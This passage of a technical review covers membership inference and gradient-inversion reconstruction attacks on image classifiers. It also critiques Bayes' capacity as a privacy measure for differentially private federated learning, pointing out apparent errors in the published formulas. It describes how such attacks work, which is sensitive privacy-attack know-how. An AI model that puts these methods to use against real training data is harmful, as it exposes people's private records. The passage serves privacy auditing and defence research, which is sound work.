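Adversarial distance uses one threshold for all images, so an easy image outside the training set can score higher than a difficult one inside it. *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (Ali, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) notes this limitation and describes attacks with shadow models as notably stronger. Its attack also alters the image, but uses the alteration that best separates shadow models trained on that image from those trained without it. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 6% of members on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while a lower-compute version of LiRA found 2% on MNIST and none on Fashion-MNIST.

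Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, replaced the distance with the number of steps the algorithm needs to get an image misclassified. They found that members and non-members often lie at similar distances. In their white-box tests, a distance-based attack did worse than the loss attack on all four CIFAR-100 networks, but better on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. Counting steps worked better than measuring distance in nearly every case, but often only slightly. They left shadow-model attacks out of the comparison because these need far more computation. Training one shadow model took half an hour, while altering an image took about 33 milliseconds.

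Kravchik Taub and colleagues did the most direct retest, using the $\ell_2$ norm because of the problem with 0s and 1s. They trained their own networks, each on half of the usual training images. The table compares their results with the AUROC of the error rule, calculated from the accuracies they report for the same networks.

| AUROC (%) | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Error rule, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-100 | Error rule, CIFAR-100 |
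|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.2 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| DenseNet | 54.9 | 54.5 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| ViT-4 (a small transformer) | 50.3 | 52.3 | 50.2 | 61.0 |

On the first three networks the two are almost identical, which suggests that the distance added no information beyond whether the network was wrong. On the transformer it did worse. At a 1% false positive rate, it found between 0.95% and 1.5% of members, when random guessing would find 1%. The strong signal from 2022 has so far appeared only with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on a handful of networks. The retest used a different norm and different networks, so it doesn't refute the 2022 results.

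Del Grosso and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they note that using one trained copy of each network could bias their assessment of that design. They also left out federated learning and attackers who watch the training. The method is now mainly a baseline for newer attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when enough shadow models are available.

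### Do such attacks matter outside the laboratory?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that most privacy attacks are less effective in practice than the literature suggests. If an attacker knows only a few facts about Marta, such as her age, job and postcode, a training record that matches them could belong to somebody else, so she can plausibly deny that it is hers. The attacker could be certain only if the training set covered the whole population, in which case everyone would be a member and membership would reveal nothing. The matching records would reveal something confidential about her only if they all contained the same value for it.

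Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review that set four requirements for a convincing membership attack. The target model must not be overfitted and must be competitively accurate, and the attack must be reliable and require a reasonable amount of computation. None of the attacks reviewed met all four. Adversarial distance takes little computation, but its false positive rates are too high to count as reliable, and the CIFAR-100 AlexNet classifies fewer than half of its test images correctly. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, may often be unnecessary.

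The argument about deniability requires a very high level of certainty, yet an insurer could act on a 90% chance that Marta has the disease. The argument is also weaker when the attacker has her actual scan, because few other people's records would match it. Even then, some doubt can remain. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who uses such an attack in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could answer that the attack also flags similar records that were never used in training.

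Del Grosso and colleagues say they published an attack that could also help wrongdoers because auditors need effective attacks to assess a model's privacy. The 2026 experiments support this. On the CIFAR-10 AlexNet, none of the four existing attacks that Kravchik Taub and colleagues tried found more than 1.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Their own attack, LeakBoost, builds an artificial image that activates the network in the same way as the candidate image, then examines the network's gradients on it. It found 20% of members on the AlexNet but less than 1% on ResNet-18, so it isn't a general solution. But an auditor with only the older attacks would have judged the AlexNet almost perfectly private, and anyone who drops differential privacy because the known attacks fail could make the same mistake.

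## Bayes' capacity as a measure of reconstruction risk in federated learning

In federated learning, the server may be able to recover Marta's scan itself from the gradient her hospital sends. In *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring that risk as the largest factor by which seeing the gradient can multiply any attacker's expected gain. The same seven authors, including Palamidessi, tested this measure more fully in their 2025 comparison of privacy notions.

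### Recovering images from gradients

*Gradient inversion* works because a gradient can contain the input almost directly. In a fully connected layer that takes a scan as input, every pixel feeds every neuron, so the gradient for the weights leading into one neuron is the scan with every pixel multiplied by the same number. If a hospital sends the gradient of one scan without noise, the server can recover the scan, except for its overall brightness.

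A gradient averaged over a batch mixes many scans, so the attacker has to search for images that would produce it. The earliest well-known attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, minimizes the distance between the candidate images' gradient and the observed one, and works only for batches of up to eight. The later Inverting Gradients attack compares only the gradients' directions and works for batches of about 100. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), newer attacks also combine information from several rounds of training, and some recover text from language models.

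Large batches still make exact recovery hard. A batch of 128 images with 256 pixels each has 32,768 unknown values, while the gradient of the small network that Biswas and colleagues attacked has only 13,700. The attacker has to make up the difference with knowledge of what real images look like. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a gap between demonstrations under controlled conditions and the risk in realistic deployments.

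### An attacker with one exact guess

Biswas and colleagues split a step of DP-SGD into a deterministic part and a random part. Once the hospital has picked its batch, it computes, clips and averages the gradients deterministically. It then adds random noise, which acts as a channel from true gradients to noisy ones. The attacker considers $N$ batches possible, all equally likely, and sees one noisy gradient before making one guess at the whole batch. The attacker gains 1 if the guess is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

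Before seeing the gradient, the attacker succeeds with probability $1/N$. Afterwards, the Bayesian attacker succeeds with probability $\frac1N\sum_y \max_x C_{x,y}$, the sum of the largest entries in the channel's columns divided by $N$. The ratio of the two is the *Bayes' capacity*:

$$\mathcal{C}(C) = \sum_y \max_x C_{x,y}.$$

It equals 1 if the channel reveals nothing and $N$ if it reveals everything.

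The same number limits attackers with other goals and other background knowledge, a result known as the Miracle Theorem. Let $g(w,x)\ge 0$ be the gain from action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The action might be a guess that counts as right if it is close enough. For any starting probabilities $\pi$,

$$\sum_y \max_w \sum_x \pi_x C_{x,y}\, g(w,x) \;\le\; \sum_y \Big(\max_x C_{x,y}\Big)\, \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x).$$

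The left side is the attacker's expected gain after the observation, and the right side is the capacity times the expected gain before it. The inequality holds because replacing each entry in a column with the column's largest entry never decreases the sum.

To see how Bayes' capacity differs from $\epsilon$, suppose Marta has one of three variants of a gene. A "noisy answer" channel reports the true variant with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A "rare disclosure" channel reveals the true variant with probability 0.1 and otherwise outputs a blank.

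| Channel | Success of one guess | Bayes' capacity | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answer | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
| Rare disclosure | 40% | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.2 | infinite |

Blind guessing succeeds a third of the time. The rare disclosure is much safer when measured by capacity, but it has no protection when measured by $\epsilon$, because disclosing a variant rules out the other two.

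Which ranking is right depends on the attacker. Suppose a blackmailer gains 1 from a correct accusation, nothing from a wrong one and 0.9 from keeping quiet. The noisy answer never makes the blackmailer more than 80% sure, so it doesn't raise their expected gain. The rare disclosure raises it from 0.9 to 0.91. Both results are within the limits set by the capacities, but their order is the reverse of the capacities' order.

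*Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with Palamidessi, explains how Bayes' capacity relates to $e^{\epsilon}$. The factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is also a capacity, but for attackers judged by their luckiest observation instead of their average over all observations. Bayes' capacity can therefore never exceed $e^{\epsilon}$, but it can be far lower.

### Capacity for continuous noise

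Gradients are continuous, so an integral replaces the sum over columns. With $f_x(y)$ for the probability density of output $y$ given secret $x$, the capacity is

$$\mathcal{C}(f) = \int \sup_x f_x(y)\,dy.$$

Take a single number between $-R$ and $R$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the output lies in that range, the secret that makes it most likely is the output itself, so the density is at its peak, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Beyond the range, the nearest endpoint is the likeliest secret, and the two half-bells outside add up to 1. The capacity is therefore

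$$1 + \frac{2R}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

or about 1.8 when $R = \sigma = 1$.

Biswas and colleagues present the integral as a new generalisation, but its logarithm was already known as *maximal leakage*. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, had also worked it out for noisy gradients. For $p$ parameters and gradients of length at most $R$, both of the Bayes' capacity papers print

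$$\frac{2Z}{\Gamma(\frac p2)\,2^{p/2}\sigma^p} + \frac{R^p}{\Gamma(\frac p2+1)\,2^{p/2}\sigma^p}, \qquad Z=\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\Gamma\Big(\frac{p-i}{2}\Big)(\sqrt2\,\sigma)^{p-i}\binom{p-1}{i}R^i.$$

The 2 in front of $Z$ is a mistake. When $R$ shrinks to zero, there is only one possible gradient and nothing to leak, so the capacity should be 1, but the formula gives 2. The proof contains a factor of one half that is missing from the final formula, and the version by Issa and colleagues has no extra 2. The mistake can at most double the capacity, which is negligible at the sizes below.

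More importantly, the proof uses $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient, but in DP-SGD with batches of $L$ records and a clipping bound of 1, it is $\sigma/L$. The result applies to an attacker who already knows every other record in the batch. In the papers' model, the whole batch is secret, so the noise is $L$ times smaller, relative to the range of possible gradients, than the proof assumes.

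### Giving two kinds of noise the same epsilon

To add von Mises-Fisher (VMF) noise, the papers' alternative to Gaussian noise, the hospital first scales its average gradient to length 1. It then draws a random direction with probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the true direction. This satisfies metric privacy, with the angle between two gradients as the distance and $\kappa$ as the scaling factor. The formula for the VMF capacity involves a Bessel function, but when $\kappa$ is much smaller than $p$, the capacity is close to $e^{\kappa-\kappa^2/(2p)}$.

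To put both kinds of noise on one scale, Biswas and colleagues use *Rényi differential privacy*. It limits the Rényi divergence between the output distributions $P$ and $Q$ for two datasets that differ in one record:

$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\Big(\frac PQ\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under one dataset than the other. The divergences of successive steps add up, and standard formulas convert the total into $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. In the 2025 paper, $\delta$ is 1/60,000, and $\epsilon = 0.49$ corresponds to $\sigma = 1.23$ for Gaussian noise and $\kappa = 75$ for VMF.

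The conversion multiplies by three because training lasts three epochs (full passes over the data), but three epochs in batches of 128 take about 1,400 noisy steps. The published values of $\epsilon$ for VMF therefore look too low for the full training run.

The conversion also assumes that one record can shift the average gradient by at most 1/128 under Gaussian noise, but can completely reverse the gradient's direction under VMF, which would rarely happen. VMF therefore needs far more noise to reach the same $\epsilon$. At $\kappa = 75$ with 13,700 parameters, the noisy gradient is on average almost perpendicular to the true one (the cosine of the angle is about 0.005). This probably explains much of what the experiment found.

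### The experiment

Biswas and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. They ran the Inverting Gradients attack for 10,000 iterations on batches of 128 and measured the mean squared error between the original and reconstructed images. A larger error means better protection. The last column gives the capacity calculated from the printed formulas, with $R = 3$ because the network has three layers, each clipped to length 1.

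| Protection | $\epsilon$ | Error, MNIST | Error, Fashion-MNIST | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.370 | 0.407 | – |
| Clipping only | – | 2.637 | 1.734 | – |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1.23$ | 0.49 | 3.923 | 2.499 | about $e^{284}$ |
| VMF, $\kappa = 75$ | 0.49 | 4.396 | 2.946 | about $e^{75}$ |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.174$ | 173 | 2.822 | 1.833 | about $e^{1945}$ |
| VMF, $\kappa = 500$ | 173 | 4.311 | 2.879 | about $e^{491}$ |

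At equal $\epsilon$, VMF protected the images better than Gaussian noise but reduced the model's accuracy much more. With $\epsilon = 0.49$, the network classified 86.56% of MNIST test images correctly under Gaussian noise and 32.97% under VMF, compared with 93.99% without protection.

$\epsilon$ did not reliably predict the error across the two kinds of noise. At $\epsilon = 173$, the Gaussian error had fallen most of the way to its level with clipping alone, while the VMF error had hardly changed. Biswas and colleagues report that capacity was a better predictor. In their plots, a smaller capacity went with a larger error, whichever noise they used.

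### Whether capacity predicts the error

The printed formulas do not reproduce that order. They give VMF at $\kappa = 500$ a larger capacity than Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 1.23$, yet VMF had the larger error on both datasets. Dividing $\sigma$ by the batch size, as the algorithm does, raises the Gaussian capacity from $e^{284}$ to about $e^{21{,}000}$ and corrects the order.

With that correction, the agreement holds for batches of 128, but this is a weak test of capacity. Every Gaussian setting now has a far larger capacity than every VMF setting, and $\epsilon$ also ranks the settings correctly within each kind of noise. Capacity adds only the prediction that VMF noise protects better than Gaussian noise, and any measure that rates VMF as safer would have passed the test.

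The paper's appendix also contains a counterexample. With batches of 16 on Fashion-MNIST and $\epsilon = 0.49$, the error was 2.801 under Gaussian noise and 2.788 under VMF. The difference is tiny, but VMF ranks as vastly safer by capacity, with or without the correction.

Such exceptions don't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound on every attacker's gain need not rank mechanisms correctly for any particular attacker. Biswas and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a smaller capacity need not mean less leakage as measured by squared error, and added in 2025 that a different attack could reverse the order. They defend capacity as the exact measure for an attacker who has one attempt to guess the data exactly and considers all candidates equally likely. But no attack in the experiment recovered an image exactly, so the experiment tested capacity on a task for which it guarantees no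 ranking.

Squared error is a doubtful measure of reconstruction quality. If the pixels were standardised in the usual way, as errors this large suggest, a plain grey square would have an error between about 1 and 2 on MNIST. That is lower than the 2.637 for clipping alone, even though Biswas and colleagues say the digits are easy to recognise in that case. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data reconstruction attacks, found no consensus on how to define them or measure their quality.

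### How much the bound rules out

Even the smallest capacity in the table, $e^{75}$, is about $3\times10^{32}$. If the attacker has a list of a million equally likely candidates, the bound on the success rate is $3\times10^{32}$ divided by a million, which is far above 1 and so excludes nothing. The bound only limits attackers who consider more than $3\times10^{32}$ batches possible. There are about $10^{616}$ ways to fill a single 16 by 16 image with 256 shades of grey, but almost all of them look like static, so an attacker would never consider them.

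The actual protection can be much better than this. Suppose the server knows that the hospital used one of two batches, whose gradients are perpendicular. At $\kappa = 75$, the VMF density implies that the server's best guess is right about 67% of the time, so the capacity for this short list is only about 1.35. At $\kappa = 500$, the guess is right 99.9% of the time, yet the reconstruction error only falls from 4.396 to 4.311. A hospital that relied on either the error or the full capacity would miss that only the stronger setting, $\kappa = 75$, hides which batch it used. Computing the capacity for realistic lists of candidates would be more informative, but neither paper does so.

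The model also covers only one observation, while the server receives an update in every round. Issa and colleagues show that the combined capacity is at most the product of the capacities of the individual rounds, so ten rounds that each allow a factor of 2 together allow at most a factor of 1,024. Over a long training run, the bound becomes useless unless each round leaks very little.

### Other measures of reconstruction risk

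The 2025 paper discusses three alternatives. *Bayes security* depends on the total variation distance between gradient distributions and has been applied to membership and attribute inference. *Fisher information leakage* gives a lower limit on the attacker's error. According to *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026), the usable limits of this type cover only unbiased attackers, which excludes those who exploit knowledge of what images look like. *Reconstruction robustness* bounds the probability of getting within a chosen distance of the true record, so it suits approximate attacks better than a measure based on exact guesses. However, *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) points out that the bound starts from how easily one could guess the most common record. An attack that recovers a very unusual patient's scan may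 stay within the bound and still be a serious breach.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) replaces the single $\epsilon$ with a curve of the error rates an attacker can achieve when testing for one record. It uses that curve to bound all three risks in its title, and its reconstruction bounds are tighter than the original robustness bounds.

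Bourne and Allison's own measure is the most direct answer to the hospital's question. It is the ratio of the attacker's error to the error of someone who knows the population but never saw the training, so a ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful. The calculation uses a limit on how many bits about one record the whole training run can reveal, together with how unpredictable the records are. The resulting bound holds even if the attacker knows every other record and sees every noisy update. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the ratio was at least 0.513 at $\epsilon = 16$, where the model's accuracy was only one percentage point below that of a model trained without privacy. A hospital could act on this number, unlike a capacity of $e^{75}$. But it is an average over records, so it doesn't rule out a close copy of one unusual scan.

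*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason why a large privacy parameter can still prevent reconstruction. Its parameter $\rho$, like $\epsilon$, is larger when protection is weaker. For records made of $d$ independent numbers, reconstruction fails when $\rho$ is much smaller than $d$, but when $\rho$ is much larger, an attack on a linear model can reach any desired accuracy. A record with thousands of pixels can therefore stay hidden at a setting that would expose a single yes-or-no fact.

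Biswas and colleagues and Gonze and colleagues regard *refinement* as a more reliable way to compare mechanisms than any single number. One mechanism refines another if further scrambling the other's output would produce the same results. The first mechanism then leaks no more than the second to any attacker, whatever the attacker wants or already knows. Often neither mechanism refines the other, as with the noisy answer and the rare disclosure. Gonze and colleagues nevertheless proved refinement for some methods that people use to randomise their own data before a company collects it. They found no such relation between two widely used methods, whose capacities crossed at an $\epsilon$ of about 7 with 50 possible values, so which one leaks more to a one-guess attacker depends on the setting.
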